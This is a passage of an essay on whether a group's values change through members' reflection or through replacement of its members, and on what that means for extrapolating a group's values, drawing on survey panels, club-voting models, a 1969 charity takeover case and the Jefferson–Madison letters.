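| Whole period | +27.2 | +17.4 |

Opinion hardly moved before 1991 because existing cohorts were becoming less tolerant, which offset the effect of more tolerant young people replacing their elders. After that, both cohort replacement and change within cohorts made opinion more tolerant, and change within cohorts had the larger effect.

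Ageing makes it harder to separate changes of mind from the effects of replacement. A person's age is the year of the survey minus the year of birth, so age, events and generation can't all vary independently. As *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data* explains, researchers still disagree about how to separate them. Kranjac and Wagmiller's figures for both changes of mind and replacement may therefore include effects of ageing. If people become stricter as they age, for example, the young will lose some of the tolerance that now sets them apart from the old.

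The split between reflection and replacement is different on other issues. In 1972, 42% of Americans wanted public libraries to ban communist books. According to The Economist's *Societies change their minds faster than people do*, 55% of those born before 1928 supported a ban, compared with 25% of those aged 26 or younger. By 2019 only a quarter of the country supported one, yet opinion within each birth cohort was almost the same as in 1972. Even the collapse of the Soviet Union seems to have changed few minds about the books.

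### Following the same people

Panel surveys interview the same people repeatedly, so they can show directly who changed. Kiley and Vaisey (2020) used them to compare two accounts of how adults form their answers in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*. In the settled dispositions account, a person's answers sometimes stray temporarily from a fixed baseline. In the active updating account, each answer starts from the last one, so changes tend to last.

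Three interviews are enough to tell these apart. If people have settled views, their first and second answers are equally good guides to their third. If they update, the second is better. Kiley and Vaisey therefore estimated

expected third answer = *α* + *φβ* × (second answer) + (1 − *φ*)*β* × (first answer),

where *α* is a constant, *β* measures how predictable people are overall, and *φ* is the weight on the more recent answer. A *φ* of 0.5 fits settled dispositions, and a value closer to 1 is evidence of lasting change.

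They applied this to 183 questions from the General Social Survey, whose interviewers followed three groups of adults for four years each between 2006 and 2014. About 40% of the questions showed no evidence of lasting change. On most questions, less than 1% of people seemed to have changed their views permanently, and no more than 5% did on any question.

One question was whether a woman who became pregnant through rape should be able to have a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all 257 had been wavering around a fixed view, about 129 would have repeated the new answer at the third interview. Instead, 147 did, so only about 18 showed signs of a lasting change.

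The exceptions included all six questions about gay rights, which showed lasting change at a time when leading politicians were changing their positions and the issue was constantly in the news. Party allegiance and churchgoing also showed lasting change, perhaps because someone who joins a church makes friends there who expect to see her again. On some questions, only the young changed. For example, people over 30 showed no detectable lasting change in how liberal or conservative they called themselves. The largest effect was on confidence in the executive branch of government, but this was mostly because people were judging a new president's administration, so it isn't evidence that their values had changed.

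Kiley and Vaisey also compared two issues on which national opinion had shifted a lot. Many individuals had changed their minds about same-sex marriage, whereas support for legal marijuana seemed to have grown mainly through replacement. The national trends alone gave no sign of this difference.

The method has an important limitation. It misses a shift in which everyone moves the same distance in the same direction, because *α* absorbs the movement and *φ* doesn't reflect it. This may be why Kiley and Vaisey found mostly settled views on abortion when other work shows opinion moving. *Does support for the legal right to an abortion differ across generations* (2026) finds little difference between generations but larger differences between survey years. Opinion turned conservative in the 1980s, more liberal in the 1990s and conservative again around 2000, then gradually became more liberal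 until 2022, the most liberal year in the series. Replacement can't easily produce swings like these, so many people probably shifted a little, together, and then shifted back.

Four years is also a short time in an adult life. Lersch's *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) used longer panels, some lasting more than thirty years, and included a model in which each person could drift steadily in their own direction. This model fitted best for 297 of 428 questions, and a model of settled dispositions fitted best for 112. But the drift was small, averaging about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years.

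The two sides needed to know how much people change, but they had partly been arguing about whether people change. In *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues proposed a measure of how much. They set aside random fluctuation and divided the remaining variation in people's answers into *D*, the lasting differences between people, and *C*, the steady change within people during the study. Their measure is *C* / (*C* + *D*). Across 609 questions from seven panels in five countries, its median was about 9%, and it never exceeded 26%. A later version of the paper reports that studies now broadly agree that adults sometimes change substantially, but that lasting change is uncommon on most matters.

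The 9% describes why people differ from one another, not how much of a country's change in values comes from people changing their minds. The lasting differences also include the effects of everything that happened to people before the study began. If a man changed his politics at 45 and joined the panel at 60, the measure counts that change as a lasting difference.

### Stable opinions and better reflection

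Ordinary life involves little of the reflection that extrapolation is supposed to model. Few of the people in these panels spent the years between interviews reading the best arguments on both sides. Their stability shows that adults seldom change under normal conditions, but they might change a great deal if they knew more. James Fishkin's deliberative polls come somewhat closer to this kind of reflection. They bring a random sample of citizens together for briefing and discussion, often over a weekend, and many participants give different answers at the end. But a weekend is short, and the organisers choose the briefing materials.

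People who change their minds in ordinary life have not necessarily done so through reflection. In *Changing Attitudes Toward Same-Sex Marriage*, Lee and Mutz (2018), who used panel data from 2008 to 2016, point out that support for same-sex marriage grew too quickly for generational replacement to be the only cause. Some of the people who changed their minds had reasons that look like learning. The Society Pages' *Same Sex, Different Attitudes* describes a 2013 poll in which about a third of them said they had come to know someone gay, and a quarter mentioned getting older, becoming more open or thinking about it more. But others said same-sex marriage had come to seem inevitable, and people's explanations of their own changes are not very reliable.

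Support for same-sex marriage has since fallen, from 71% in 2023 to about 65% in a Gallup poll that The Journal's *Attitudes toward same-sex marriage and transgender issues are shifting, Gallup poll shows* reported in 2026. Most of the fall was among Republicans. Replacement can't explain such a fast fall, and it has generally raised support, so some people have presumably changed their minds back. The earlier shift towards support and the recent shift away from it can't both be the result of people reflecting their way towards the same answer, and a survey can't show which shift people would endorse if they were better informed.

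Jansson and Strimling (2025), in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, tested whether people would move in a predictable direction if they heard more arguments. In the study, 375 Americans took positions on nine moral issues and then read short arguments about them. Arguments from care and fairness persuaded both liberals and conservatives, while arguments from loyalty, authority and tradition persuaded only conservatives. The Institute for Futures Studies, in *Built-in moral tilt in the public debate*, suggests that this helps explain why moral opinion in many countries drifts in a liberal direction.

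If that is right, many of the considerations that will shape a group's later values are ones its present members already find persuasive, and extrapolating those members' values could predict part of the change. But people in the experiment responded to a few short texts, and the panel studies give good reason to doubt that new opinions last. Evidence on real conversation also gives the idea less support. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2022) found that liberals who often discuss politics hold more liberal moral opinions than those who seldom do, but that discussion made little difference among conservatives. Since nobody assigned people to discuss politics, even the pattern among liberals may only mean that committed liberals discuss it more.

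### What makes newcomers different

In the club, 76% of newcomers want to let dogs into the wood. They may have read new research showing that dogs on leads don't disturb the birds, or they may have grown up with dogs and like them. The decomposition gives the same 18 points in both cases. But if the newcomers have learned something, the older members could learn it too, and extrapolating their values would lead to the same conclusion. If the newcomers only had a different upbringing, there may be nothing for the older members to learn.

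When Kranjac and Wagmiller took account of changes in the population's education, religious attendance, political views and several other characteristics, the part of the shift in attitudes due to replacement fell by 46% over the whole period. This suggests that later generations were more tolerant partly because they differed in these ways. But the list mixes schooling, which may give people better information, with churchgoing and politics, which may simply reflect how their parents raised them.

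Edelmann and colleagues compared Americans with and without a college degree and found that, on more than 80% of the questions, lasting change accounted for a smaller share of the variation among graduates. Even if education caused this difference, the finding doesn't show whether reflection was responsible. Graduates may have already thought the issues through, but they may also have become surer of whatever they believed when they graduated.

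A better test is whether older people accept the newcomers' reasons once they hear them. Many did on same-sex relationships, since every generation became more accepting after 1991, but few were persuaded about communist books in almost half a century. This suggests that extrapolating present members' values would predict some later values and miss others, though people who were never persuaded might have been persuaded under better conditions.

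### Firms that choose people like themselves

A firm can replace all its people and keep the same values. Suppose all 600 people at the manufacturer known for lifetime repairs leave over twenty years, and everyone hired in their place cares just as much about repairs. Replacement then contributes nothing to the formula because the newcomers think like the people who left.

The psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued in 1987 that organisations are shaped by who joins and who leaves. People apply to places that suit them (attraction), managers hire those who seem to fit (selection), and those who don't fit leave (attrition), so the staff should become more alike over time. In *Personality and organizations*, Schneider, Smith and colleagues tested part of this on about 13,000 managers in 142 American organisations and found that managers in the same organisation tended to have similar personalities.

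That result fits the theory, but it doesn't show how the managers came to be alike. They might have been alike when they joined, or working together might have changed them. To separate these explanations, researchers need to follow people from job to job. *The Emergence of Similar Personalities in Similar Occupations* (Rossetti, 2025) does this for occupations, using German records of people's careers from 2005 to 2017. *Do birds of a feather flock, fly, and continue to fly together?*, by Oh and colleagues, examined attraction, selection and attrition separately over several rounds of data. According to the Fox School of Business's summary, *Do Birds of a Feather Fly to Work Together?*, the study found that organisations become more homogeneous over time.

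Smaller tests have given the theory less support. *Do People Make the Place?* describes a study of people choosing between job offers from two organisations. Those who chose differently also differed in their need for achievement, but not in any of the other needs measured. *Reframing Turnover/Personality Research in the Context of the Attraction-Selection-Attrition Hypothesis* found no relationship between similarity of personality and who left. Overall, there is better evidence that organisations differ in the kinds of people they contain than there is for each step that is supposed to produce those differences. Personality is also distinct from values, since two equally conscientious managers can disagree about whether to keep repairing old machines at a loss.

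In Schneider's theory, founders have a large influence because they choose the first staff, who then attract and choose others. James Baron, Michael Hannan and Diane Burton studied young technology companies in Silicon Valley and found in 2001 that when leaders abandoned the founders' original idea of how to employ people, more staff left, especially the longest-serving. If the people who disagreed with the new approach had left, a later survey might find that the staff agreed with it, although few of them had changed their minds.

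### What the findings mean for each view

Defenders of the present-member view can reply that they never meant to predict how opinion would actually develop. When asked whether his procedure would extend historical trends, Yudkowsky answered that it would model each mind and estimate what that person would think after learning more, sitting down to think for a year, or growing up for another fifty years. No panel study has tested this kind of reflection, but the findings do weaken the hope that living people, left to themselves, will come to share their successors' views.

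A defender could concede that later values are no better than earlier ones. This is consistent, but a slaveholder in 1800 could have said the same about the values of 2000. To answer him, the defender has to claim that the slaveholder would have rejected slavery if he had reflected properly, and the survey evidence neither confirms nor refutes that.

If newcomers bring most of the change in a group's values, that supports the future-member view, because a base without them leaves out much of what the group will come to value. It doesn't matter on this view whether they learned more or just grew up differently, since they will be members either way. Some of them are also easier to predict because their dispositions are already settled. A club that recruits people in their forties could ask people now in their thirties about the wood and expect most of their answers to hold for ten years, but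 a nation can't do this for citizens who haven't been born.

On the institution view, the interesting cases are those where rules change people's values. Kranjac and Wagmiller cite research suggesting that legalising same-sex marriage made residents more accepting, though other research found a backlash in some states when the federal government imposed it. Public attitudes also influenced the law. By 2014, the year before the Supreme Court made same-sex marriage legal nationwide, 49% of Americans already saw nothing wrong with same-sex relationships.

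Firms that keep their character after replacing all their staff seem to be the best evidence for this view, since something other than the members must be preserving their values. But if Schneider is right, the values last in large part because people keep hiring others like themselves. Whoever does the hiring then influences the firm's later values at least as much as anyone who interprets its charter.

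## When the decision changes who the members will be

A firm that hires new employees chooses some of the people who will later judge that decision. A nation does the same when it sets its immigration rules, and so does a club that doubles its membership fee and loses its poorer members. Such decisions change the extrapolation base, the set of people whose values are extrapolated. The question of what the group would want on reflection may then have a different answer for each option, because each option leads to a different set of members.

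One test is to work out, for each option, who would belong to the group if it chose that option and what those people would choose on reflection. An option is self-confirming if they would choose that same option. In the notation for groups that change, let *r*ₐ be the course of events that follows option *a*, and let *n* be a date after the decision. Then *a* is self-confirming if *S*(*r*ₐ, *n*) would on reflection choose *a*. The date matters because one decision can keep changing the membership for decades.

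### Two towns

Suppose a town of 1,000 people has to decide whether to admit 500 more. After full reflection, 550 residents would oppose admission and 450 would favour it, while all 500 newcomers would favour it. The town would endorse a refusal by 550 to 450, but if it admitted the newcomers, its 1,500 people would endorse that by 950 to 550. Both options are self-confirming, because most of the town's people would endorse whichever one it chose. The club with the wood was in the same position when its 50 volunteers asked to join.

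In a second town, 550 of the 1,000 residents favour admission and 450 oppose it, but all 500 newcomers would have decided against it. This could happen if the newcomers are city people who love very small places. Each is glad to have a house in the town but thinks it was better with 1,000 people and should have turned the rest away. Neither option is self-confirming, because if the town refuses, 550 of its 1,000 people wish it hadn't, and if it admits the newcomers, 950 of its 1,500 people wish it had refused.

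On the present-member view, the first town should refuse the newcomers and the second should admit them, even though the second town will then regret it. The future-member view has a bigger problem, because the decision determines who the future members will be, and their views are supposed to settle the decision. It supports both options in the first town and neither in the second. The institution view avoids this problem only if the town has a purpose or a record that bears on the question, for example if its founders meant it as a refuge.

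The second town fits Yudkowsky's idea of muddle, since it turns against whatever it gets, like the man with the banana. But all 1,500 people have settled, consistent opinions, so an AI that looked for muddle in one person at a time would find none. The group's answer reverses only because different people are giving it.

Yudkowsky wanted muddle to weaken the case for acting more quickly than it weakens the case for holding back. If people's wishes became too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down safely, rather than guess. This is sensible in the bananas example, but in the town, leaving the problem pending means admitting nobody, which is one of the two options, and most of the people living there would object to it.

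Passing the test doesn't make an option right either. If the selfish 80% in Yudkowsky's example shut out the 20% who care about fairness, everyone who still counts will approve. A group could make almost any policy pass by first getting rid of everyone who objects to it. The test is more useful as a warning, because the group will predictably regret an option that fails it.

### Members who foresee later votes

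Members who think ahead will also consider how newcomers will vote. Several economists have modelled groups that vote on their own membership. Their results matter here because the people in the models foresee everything, as people with full knowledge and plenty of time to think presumably would.

Barberà, Maschler and Shalev (2001), in *Voting for Voters*, studied a society that lasts for a fixed number of periods. At the start of each period, every member may vote for as many candidates as he likes, one vote is enough to admit a candidate, and nobody leaves. In the simplest version, each person regards everyone else as a friend or an enemy. He gains one point for every period he spends with a friend and loses slightly more than one for every period with an enemy.

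A founder in this society can always admit his friends without help, but he may do better to postpone admitting a friend who would bring in enemies. He may even benefit from voting for an enemy. In one four-period example, a founder has five friends, each of whom has one friend of his own whom the founder dislikes. These five friends of friends all like Dan, who likes only Eve. Nobody else likes Dan or Eve.

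If the founder admits just his five friends at the start, they bring in their own friends in the second period. He does better if he admits Eve as well:

1. While Eve is outside, the friends of friends would put off admitting Dan until the last period, because Dan would bring in Eve and they dislike her.
2. Once Eve is a member, they have no reason to wait, so they would admit Dan as soon as they could.
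3. The founder's five friends dislike Dan. To keep him out, they leave their own friends outside until the last period.

The founder scores 11 points with Eve and 4 without her, ignoring the small extra penalty for enemies. Someone reading the society's minutes would conclude that he wanted her there.

Roberts (2015), in *Dynamic voting in clubs*, models a club whose members can leave as well as join. People enter in a fixed order of seniority and leave in the reverse order, and the club chooses its size by majority vote. His main assumption is that people later in the order favour a larger club more than those before them do. The member in the middle of the order therefore decides each vote, though a different person is in the middle whenever the size changes. Roberts proves that the club either grows or shrinks until it settles at one size, and never cycles between sizes.

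It may stop at a size that most of its members dislike. In an example adapted from his, the club changes size in steps of ten. When it has 130 members, the middle member would most like it to have 120. But at 120 the middle member is someone more senior, who would cut the club straight to 100. Suppose that a member's loss each year is the square of the number of steps between the actual size and the size she wants. Staying at 130 costs the middle member 1 every year. Cutting to 120 costs her nothing in the first year and 4 in every year after that. If each year matters to her *δ* times as much as the year before, she prefers to stay when

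1 / (1 − *δ*) ≤ 4*δ* / (1 − *δ*),

which means when *δ* is at least ¼. So unless she cares very little about the future, the club stays at 130, although a majority would rather have 120 if they could be sure of stopping there.

Roberts also explains why a club may keep wanting to grow. If 100 members share a cost of £10,000, one more member saves each of them about £1. The newcomer will slightly shift the vote on how much to spend, but the middle member was already getting the amount she wanted, so a tiny change leaves her almost as well off. She therefore wants to admit somebody, and the next middle member will too. Roberts suggests that the European Union may be a club of this kind.

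Partnerships and trade unions can shrink instead, because each member gains when fewer people share the benefits. The middle member by seniority would like to remove everyone junior to her. If she would lose little by being removed later, a club of 400 might halve to 200 and then to 100. But she keeps her juniors if she would lose a lot, because she would be the next to be removed.

Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin extended this reasoning to constitutions in *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions and Clubs* (2012). In one of their examples, an elite rules an absolute monarchy, but both the elite and the middle class would prefer a constitutional one. A constitutional monarchy would put the middle class in control, however, and the middle class would then move to full democracy, which the elite likes least. If the elite cares enough about the future, it keeps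 the absolute monarchy, so fear of how later voters will use their power blocks a change that both groups want.

The constitution the elite likes best differs from the one it would vote for, so an extrapolation of its values would depend on which of the two it used. The one it likes best is the better guide to its values, since its vote also reflects its forecast of what other people will do. But anyone who put that constitution in place would have to either accept the democracy that followed or stop the middle class from choosing it.

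All these models assume fixed preferences and no persuasion, so they show what can happen but not how often it does. Real newcomers may act in ways nobody expected. In his paper in Bowman's collection, Goodin describes the run-up to the Reform Act of 1832, which gave many middle-class British men the vote. The *Poor Man's Guardian*, a radical newspaper, expected these men to help working men win the vote too. Once they could vote, they wanted to conserve institutions they had once attacked. Predicting their votes from their complaints as outsiders would have been a mistake, which is a reason to model future members as they will be after they join.

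### Firms whose voters can sell

In a firm, people can buy and sell membership, so whichever result they expect from a vote can be self-confirming, because the expectation changes who votes. Suppose the manufacturer that repairs its products for life has 100 shares, and owners of 55 want to keep the repairs while owners of 45 want to end them. If investors expect the repairs to end, some of the owners who care about them will sell to people who don't. Once ten shares have changed hands, 55 of the 100 votes favour ending the repairs. If investors expect the repairs to continue, some opponents will sell instead, and the majority for keeping them will grow.

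Levit, Malenko and Maug (2024), in *Trading and Shareholder Democracy*, analysed a model with this kind of feedback. In their model, expectations about whether a proposal will pass can be self-fulfilling, so the same firm with the same investors can end up with different outcomes. Making shares easier to trade can leave shareholders worse off, because it lets those with extreme views gain more weight in the vote. The share price can also move in the opposite direction to shareholders' welfare, so it is not a reliable measure of whether they are better off.

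An earlier version, *Trading and Shareholder Voting* (2019), adds that shareholders who intend to buy more shares may prefer a decision that lowers the price. Leaving decisions to a board is often better, but shareholders may refuse to appoint the best board if a worse one would increase their trading profits. A later paper by the same economists, *The Voting Premium* (2026), considers a large shareholder who owns less than half of a firm and can change the electorate by buying out those who disagree.

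On the present-member view, these results make it hard to say what a listed firm values. On any given day, some of its shareholders bought because of what they expected the firm to do. Extrapolating the shareholders' wishes therefore partly repeats the market's forecast, which may have been wrong about what the previous shareholders wanted.

### The Scientologists and the charity

In 1969, Scientologists joined Britain's National Association for Mental Health, a charity, and recruited new members to change its policy. *In the High Court*, a chapter of C. H. Rolph's book about the dispute, sets out the evidence. The charity had about 1,800 voting members, who each paid two guineas a year. Members had to attend the annual meeting to vote there, and perhaps 50 to 75 usually came. About 15 people a month applied to join that summer, but 215 applied between 12 and 31 October, and another 112 in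 the first twelve days of November, 80 of them on a single day. Many paid with postal orders from a post office near the Scientologists' London bookshop.

On 7 November, five days before the annual meeting, a firm of solicitors delivered nominations for the charity's council. The candidate for chairman was David Gaiman, the Church of Scientology's public relations officer. On 10 November the existing council asked 302 people to resign. Under the charity's rules, the request ended their membership at once, but they could appeal to a general meeting. Eight Scientologists then obtained a court order that in effect postponed the annual meeting. Christianity Today's *Cult Wins Round One* described their campaign as an "audacious takeover bid".

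Gaiman swore that he and the others accepted the charity's aims but thought its leaders were not pursuing them. They objected to some psychiatric treatments and believed the charity needed new ideas, debate and even dissent. He said that no more than about 150 Scientologists had joined that year. Their barrister argued that this could hardly be a takeover when other members outnumbered them twelve to one. Megarry, the judge, answered that a hundred Scientologists in London would be more eloquent than a thousand members in the country.

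Lord Balniel, the charity's chairman, similarly argued that the meeting would not reveal what most members wanted, because members all over the country could not travel to London at a few days' notice. The vice-chairman, a psychiatrist, expected his profession to cut its ties with the charity if one faction came to dominate it. He also feared that many staff would resign and that local authorities would withdraw the patients they paid the charity to look after.

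Megarry heard the case in March 1970 and refused to restore the expelled members while they waited for a full trial. He ruled that the power to expel them was valid, that the council did not have to give them a hearing first, and that it had acted in good faith for the members as a whole. According to the summary in *Gaiman v The National Association for Mental Health*, he also said that a breach of the council's duty would not have cancelled the expulsions, because a "breach of trust is not a nullity, but a ground for complaint".

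The Scientologists' barrister had objected that his clients were part of the whole whose interests the council claimed to protect. On Megarry's reading, they had ceased to be members the moment the council acted, so "the whole" meant everybody except them. This made the expulsion almost self-confirming, because the people who might have objected no longer counted as members. The council later readmitted 49 people who had no connection with Scientology. In July 1970 a general meeting voted one by one on the appeals of 181 others and readmitted some of them.

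Megarry's advice to look at the interests of present and future members as a whole is useful when a council must decide how much to save, but it doesn't help much when two factions are fighting over who the future members will be. If Gaiman had become chairman, many psychiatrists would probably have left, and people who shared his opinions would have had more reason to join. Under the old council, the charity would have kept recruiting from its usual circles.

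Extrapolation would have removed some of the danger. The Scientologists had a chance of winning only because so few other members came to meetings. Even after all the publicity, 135 voting members attended the annual meeting, fewer than the 150 Scientologists Gaiman counted. A procedure that consulted everyone on the membership list would have set those 150 against nearly 1,800 others, so the council could have discovered what its members valued without expelling anybody, though it still needed some way to protect the election it was about to hold in one room in London.

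### Choosing members for their opinions

The council removed people because of how it expected them to vote. A group can get a similar result more quietly by choosing whom to admit. Of the 100 members who own the wood, 60 would sell it and 40 would keep it open. Suppose 50 people apply to join, and 10 of them would sell the wood while 40 would keep it open. If the club admits all of them, members favor keeping the wood open by 80 to 70. If it admits only the 10, members favor selling by 70 to 40. Each of those ten may be an excellent member with a sincere and well-considered opinion.

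The applications would show what the club had done, but more reflection would not, since the ten would still want to sell however long they thought about it. If the people a group admits differ sharply in opinion from the people who applied, and nothing relevant to the group's purpose explains the difference, the new members' agreement is poor evidence of what the group values.

Governments can likewise manufacture agreement by driving their opponents abroad. In another paper in Bowman's collection, Ashwini Vasanthakumar argues that exiles often still have a stake in what happens in their country and may therefore legitimately influence its politics. That is a good reason to keep them in the base as well. A procedure that consulted only the people who remained would reward the government for expelling the others.

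The United States Supreme Court considered a milder kind of exclusion in *Carrington v. Rash* (1965). Texas barred soldiers who had moved there from voting while they remained in the armed forces, partly because it feared they would take over elections in the small communities around their bases. The court held that a state may not exclude genuine residents because of how they might vote. A charity has more freedom because it exists for a purpose and can reasonably refuse people who oppose that purpose. Gaiman's case was harder because he said he supported the charity's purpose. The council thought his beliefs were incompatible with the charity's aims, but it was judging a rival for its own seats.

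A group can also bring up its own supporters. Suppose a religious commune teaches its children that outsiders are wicked and lets them hear nothing else. When they grow up, they endorse the commune and the way it raised them. Extrapolation does help here, because it means working out what they would think if they knew more, including what outsiders are like and what their teachers kept from them. Some would still choose the commune. All parents influence their children's values, so nobody can require an upbringing that has no influence. A more reasonable test is whether the adult would still hold her opinion of the commune after learning how she was led to form it.

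Digital minds would make this much easier, since whoever controlled one could copy it. Ludvig Beckman and Jonas Hultin Rosenberg, also in Bowman's collection, ask whether AI systems could belong to a democratic people. They conclude that neither the all-affected principle nor the all-subjected principle rules it out. A system would have to meet standards of agency, roughly the ability to form aims and act on them, and of patiency, roughly the capacity for things to go well or badly for it. They think it is uncertain whether any AI will ever meet these standards.

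Those standards determine which kinds of being could join, but they don't limit how many. Suppose the club has one digital member who wants to close the wood, and the other 99 members want it open. If she makes 99 copies of herself, 100 of the 199 members will want it closed. Each copy is as much an agent as she is, and has as much to lose. Moret's proposal to add new beings to the base as they come into existence would give every copy a say.

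The club could make the copies share a single vote, which removes the incentive to create them. This seems right on the day she makes them, because the other 99 add nothing to what she already thinks, but it would be much harder to defend after thirty years of separate lives, when the copies might disagree with one another as much as any hundred people do. A copy could vote with her at once, whereas a child takes about eighteen years to reach voting age and often votes against her parents, so the club might treat copies differently even though parents don't lose part of their vote when they have children. A fair rule might start the copies with one vote between them and give them more as their opinions diverge. Somebody would have to measure the divergence, and copies who wanted more votes would have a reason to exaggerate it.

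### What the remedies cost

A group has three main ways to prevent a decision from determining who judges it. It can require both its old and its new members to approve a change, limit how fast its membership can change, or fix the base (the people whose reflection counts) before it makes the choice. The table applies these methods to the two towns.

| Remedy | First town | Second town |
|---|---|---|
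| Old and new members must both approve | Refuse, because the residents object | Refuse, because the newcomers object |
| Admit at most 99 people | Only refusal is self-confirming | Only admission is self-confirming |
| Fix the base as the 1,000 residents | Refuse, by 550 to 450 | Admit, by 550 to 450 |
| Fix the base as residents and possible newcomers | Admit, by 950 to 550 | Refuse, by 950 to 550 |

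Some treaties require double approval. A country joins the European Union only if every existing member agrees and the country ratifies the terms. France kept Britain out of the European Communities in the 1960s, and Norwegian voters turned down membership in 1972 and 1994. The rule gives both sides a veto, and it works best against expulsion, because the 20% in Yudkowsky's example could refuse to go.

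It also favours leaving things as they are, whoever benefits from that. Swiss men could have used it to keep women from voting for as long as they liked, and the mental health charity could never have removed a determined group of infiltrators. Nobody can ask for the consent of people who have not yet been born or copied.

Limits on changing the membership are less drastic. In both towns the residents' majority is 100, so 99 newcomers can't overturn it even if they all agree. If nobody's opinion depends on the number admitted, the first town would still regret letting in 99 people, by 550 to 549, and the second would be glad of it by the same margin. But a cap only delays the point at which newcomers can overturn the majority. If the 550 in the second town used their majority to admit another 99, opponents would outnumber them by 648 to 550.

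A one-year waiting period before new members could vote would have suited the charity better. People who applied in the October rush could not have voted in November, and the council could have left the Scientologists alone while it found out what they were like. Roberts considers admitting people permanently without a vote, which lets existing members enjoy a larger club without having to accept the decisions its full membership would make. He notes that this might not be in their interest, because majority voting does not always serve them well and newcomers' votes could improve the results. The stronger objection is that people who live under a town's rules for years without a say have a reasonable complaint, even if giving them a vote would mean that the existing voters are outvoted.

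Unlike the self-confirming test, fixing the base always produces an answer, but the choice of base can decide the outcome. In both towns, consulting only the residents gives the opposite result from consulting everyone who might live there. The smaller base leaves outsiders dependent on the residents' goodwill. With the larger base, outsiders can outvote the residents if enough of them want to move in. The larger base also tends to grow, as Goodin's argument about everyone possibly affected suggests, and it includes people who will never exist when the decision affects who is born.

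Roberts's model gives a reason to count potential members as well as current ones. A planner who tries to do the best for a club's current members will change her aim every time the membership changes, so she may keep revising the club's size. If she counts all current and potential members from the start, her aim stays the same, and she can move to the best size in one step and stay there. That consistency is useful to a planner who is trying to make people better off, but it is less clearly an advantage when the task is to find out what a particular town values, since most of the people counted may never live there.

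For that task, it seems best to fix the base as the people who belong before anyone proposes the change, and to keep counting anyone the change removes. Otherwise a faction could get the answer it wants by recruiting new members or expelling existing ones. The rule does let the second town take a step it will regret, but its residents would know this in advance and could decide whether they minded.

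The date has to come before the proposal as well as the decision. If the charity had announced in September that it would consult everyone who was a member at the end of October, the Scientologists could have joined in time to be consulted. People have suggested fixing the base of CEV at a stated second for the same reason. A group also can't keep using the same list for every later decision. If a town still consulted only its 2026 residents in 2070, most of the people on its list would have died or moved away.

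## How long one reading of a group's values holds

Because a group's membership keeps changing, anyone who extrapolates its values has to decide how long the result will represent the group. In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter from Paris dated 6 September 1789, Jefferson asked whether one generation has a right to bind another, and answered that every law and constitution expires after nineteen years. His method works for any statement that people make in a group's name, because it measures how long those people remain a majority of the group.

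### Jefferson's nineteen years

Jefferson thought that the earth belongs to the living "in usufruct", meaning that they may live off it but not use it up. He argued that a man's rights over his land end when he dies. If his son or a creditor then takes the land, he does so under an inheritance rule made by the living, and the dead man has no power to insist on it. Jefferson also argued that a society's rights are only the sum of its members' rights, so if no member can bind the land after death, all of them together can't either.

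A real society doesn't die on a particular day, so he began by imagining one whose members are all born on the same day, come of age at 21 and die together at 55. At 21 they may bind themselves for 34 years, at 22 for 33, and at 54 for one. The next generation then starts free of their debts and laws.

For real societies, which gain and lose people every day, Jefferson let a decision last until a majority of the people who were adults when it was made had died. He took a table in which the French naturalist Buffon had recorded 23,994 deaths by age, and imagined a society where that many people are born every year and die at the ages in the table. Of the 617,703 people alive in this society at any time, 348,417 are over 21. Half of those adults will be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded up to 19 years. He wrote that enforcing a law for longer is "an act of force, and not of right."

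The calculation depends on the claim that a society's rights are the sum of its members' rights, which defenders of the institution view deny. If a nation is an agent that outlives its citizens, it doesn't end after nineteen years, and Burke and Rubenfeld would both say it may keep older commitments.

Nineteen years is also generous on Jefferson's own terms, because he counted all the adults eligible to take part in a decision, including those who opposed it. Suppose 60% of adults support a law, supporters and opponents die at the same rate, and the adult population stays the same size. The surviving supporters stop being a majority of adults once a sixth of the original adults have died, well before nineteen years have passed.

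Jefferson expected the objection that later generations can repeal any law they dislike. He replied that a power of repeal would be as good as an expiry date only if the majority could always get its way fairly. In practice, he argued, the people can't all assemble, their representation is unequal, and every proposal has to get past various checks. Factions capture public bodies, and bribery and private interests lead representatives astray. He concluded that a law that expires is easier to control than one that must be repealed.

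Extrapolation could reveal what later members want without requiring them to win a vote, which would remove some of these obstacles. But somebody would have to decide to run it again, and people who benefit from the old result may prevent that. Meanwhile, officials would go on applying the old result, just as, on the Mediated Subjection View, they apply a past generation's laws.

### Madison's reply

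James Madison, who had done much to shape the United States Constitution, replied in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, dated 4 February 1790, less than a year after the Constitution began operating. He called Jefferson's idea a great one but doubted that it suited human affairs.

Madison argued that nature gives the living only the earth in its natural state. The dead have improved it, and people who enjoy the improvements owe something for them. Some debts also serve the unborn. Borrowing to repel a conquest spares many later generations its effects. He thought that the debt the United States then owed was perhaps mainly for posterity's benefit, and that nineteen years might not be long enough to repay it.

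This answer works well for money but less well for values, because a nation can owe money for a war whose aims it no longer shares. The point about improvements carries over in part. If the club's members spend years finding out how to keep an old wood safe for visitors, their successors would be foolish to throw that knowledge away. They should inherit the evidence and reasons behind the old reading, but they don't have to accept its conclusion.

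Madison also expected expiry dates to cause disorder. If the people couldn't agree on a new constitution in time, the country would have no government. Regular revision might create new factions. No constitution would last long enough to earn the respect that comes with age, which he thought helped even the most rational government. If ordinary laws expired as well, most property rights would expire too. Property would lose value as the date approached, and people who wanted to revive the old rules would fight people who wanted new ones.

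He saw no solution except tacit assent, the doctrine that people accept an established law if they don't object to it. He thought even majority rule depends on it, because a minority has no natural duty to obey a majority. Everyone must therefore have agreed to be bound by majority votes, but someone who comes of age later has never expressly done so. If silence doesn't count as agreement, either the whole society must unanimously pass every law again whenever it gains new members, or each new adult must expressly accept majority rule.

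Madison was right that no society could run that way, but silence is poor evidence of what people think. In *Whose constitution?* (2019), the political scientist Jörg Tremmel imagines a clause that only a 75% majority can remove. For a hundred years, between 67% and 74% of citizens want it gone but always fail to remove it. It would be absurd to say that the people had tacitly agreed to it. Tremmel also reports the philosopher Michael Otsuka's condition that silence counts as agreement only if a person has a realistic chance to leave. Members can leave a club far more easily than citizens can leave a country, so silence is better evidence in a club. But if the critics have all left, the silence of those who remain is no evidence of what the original members thought.

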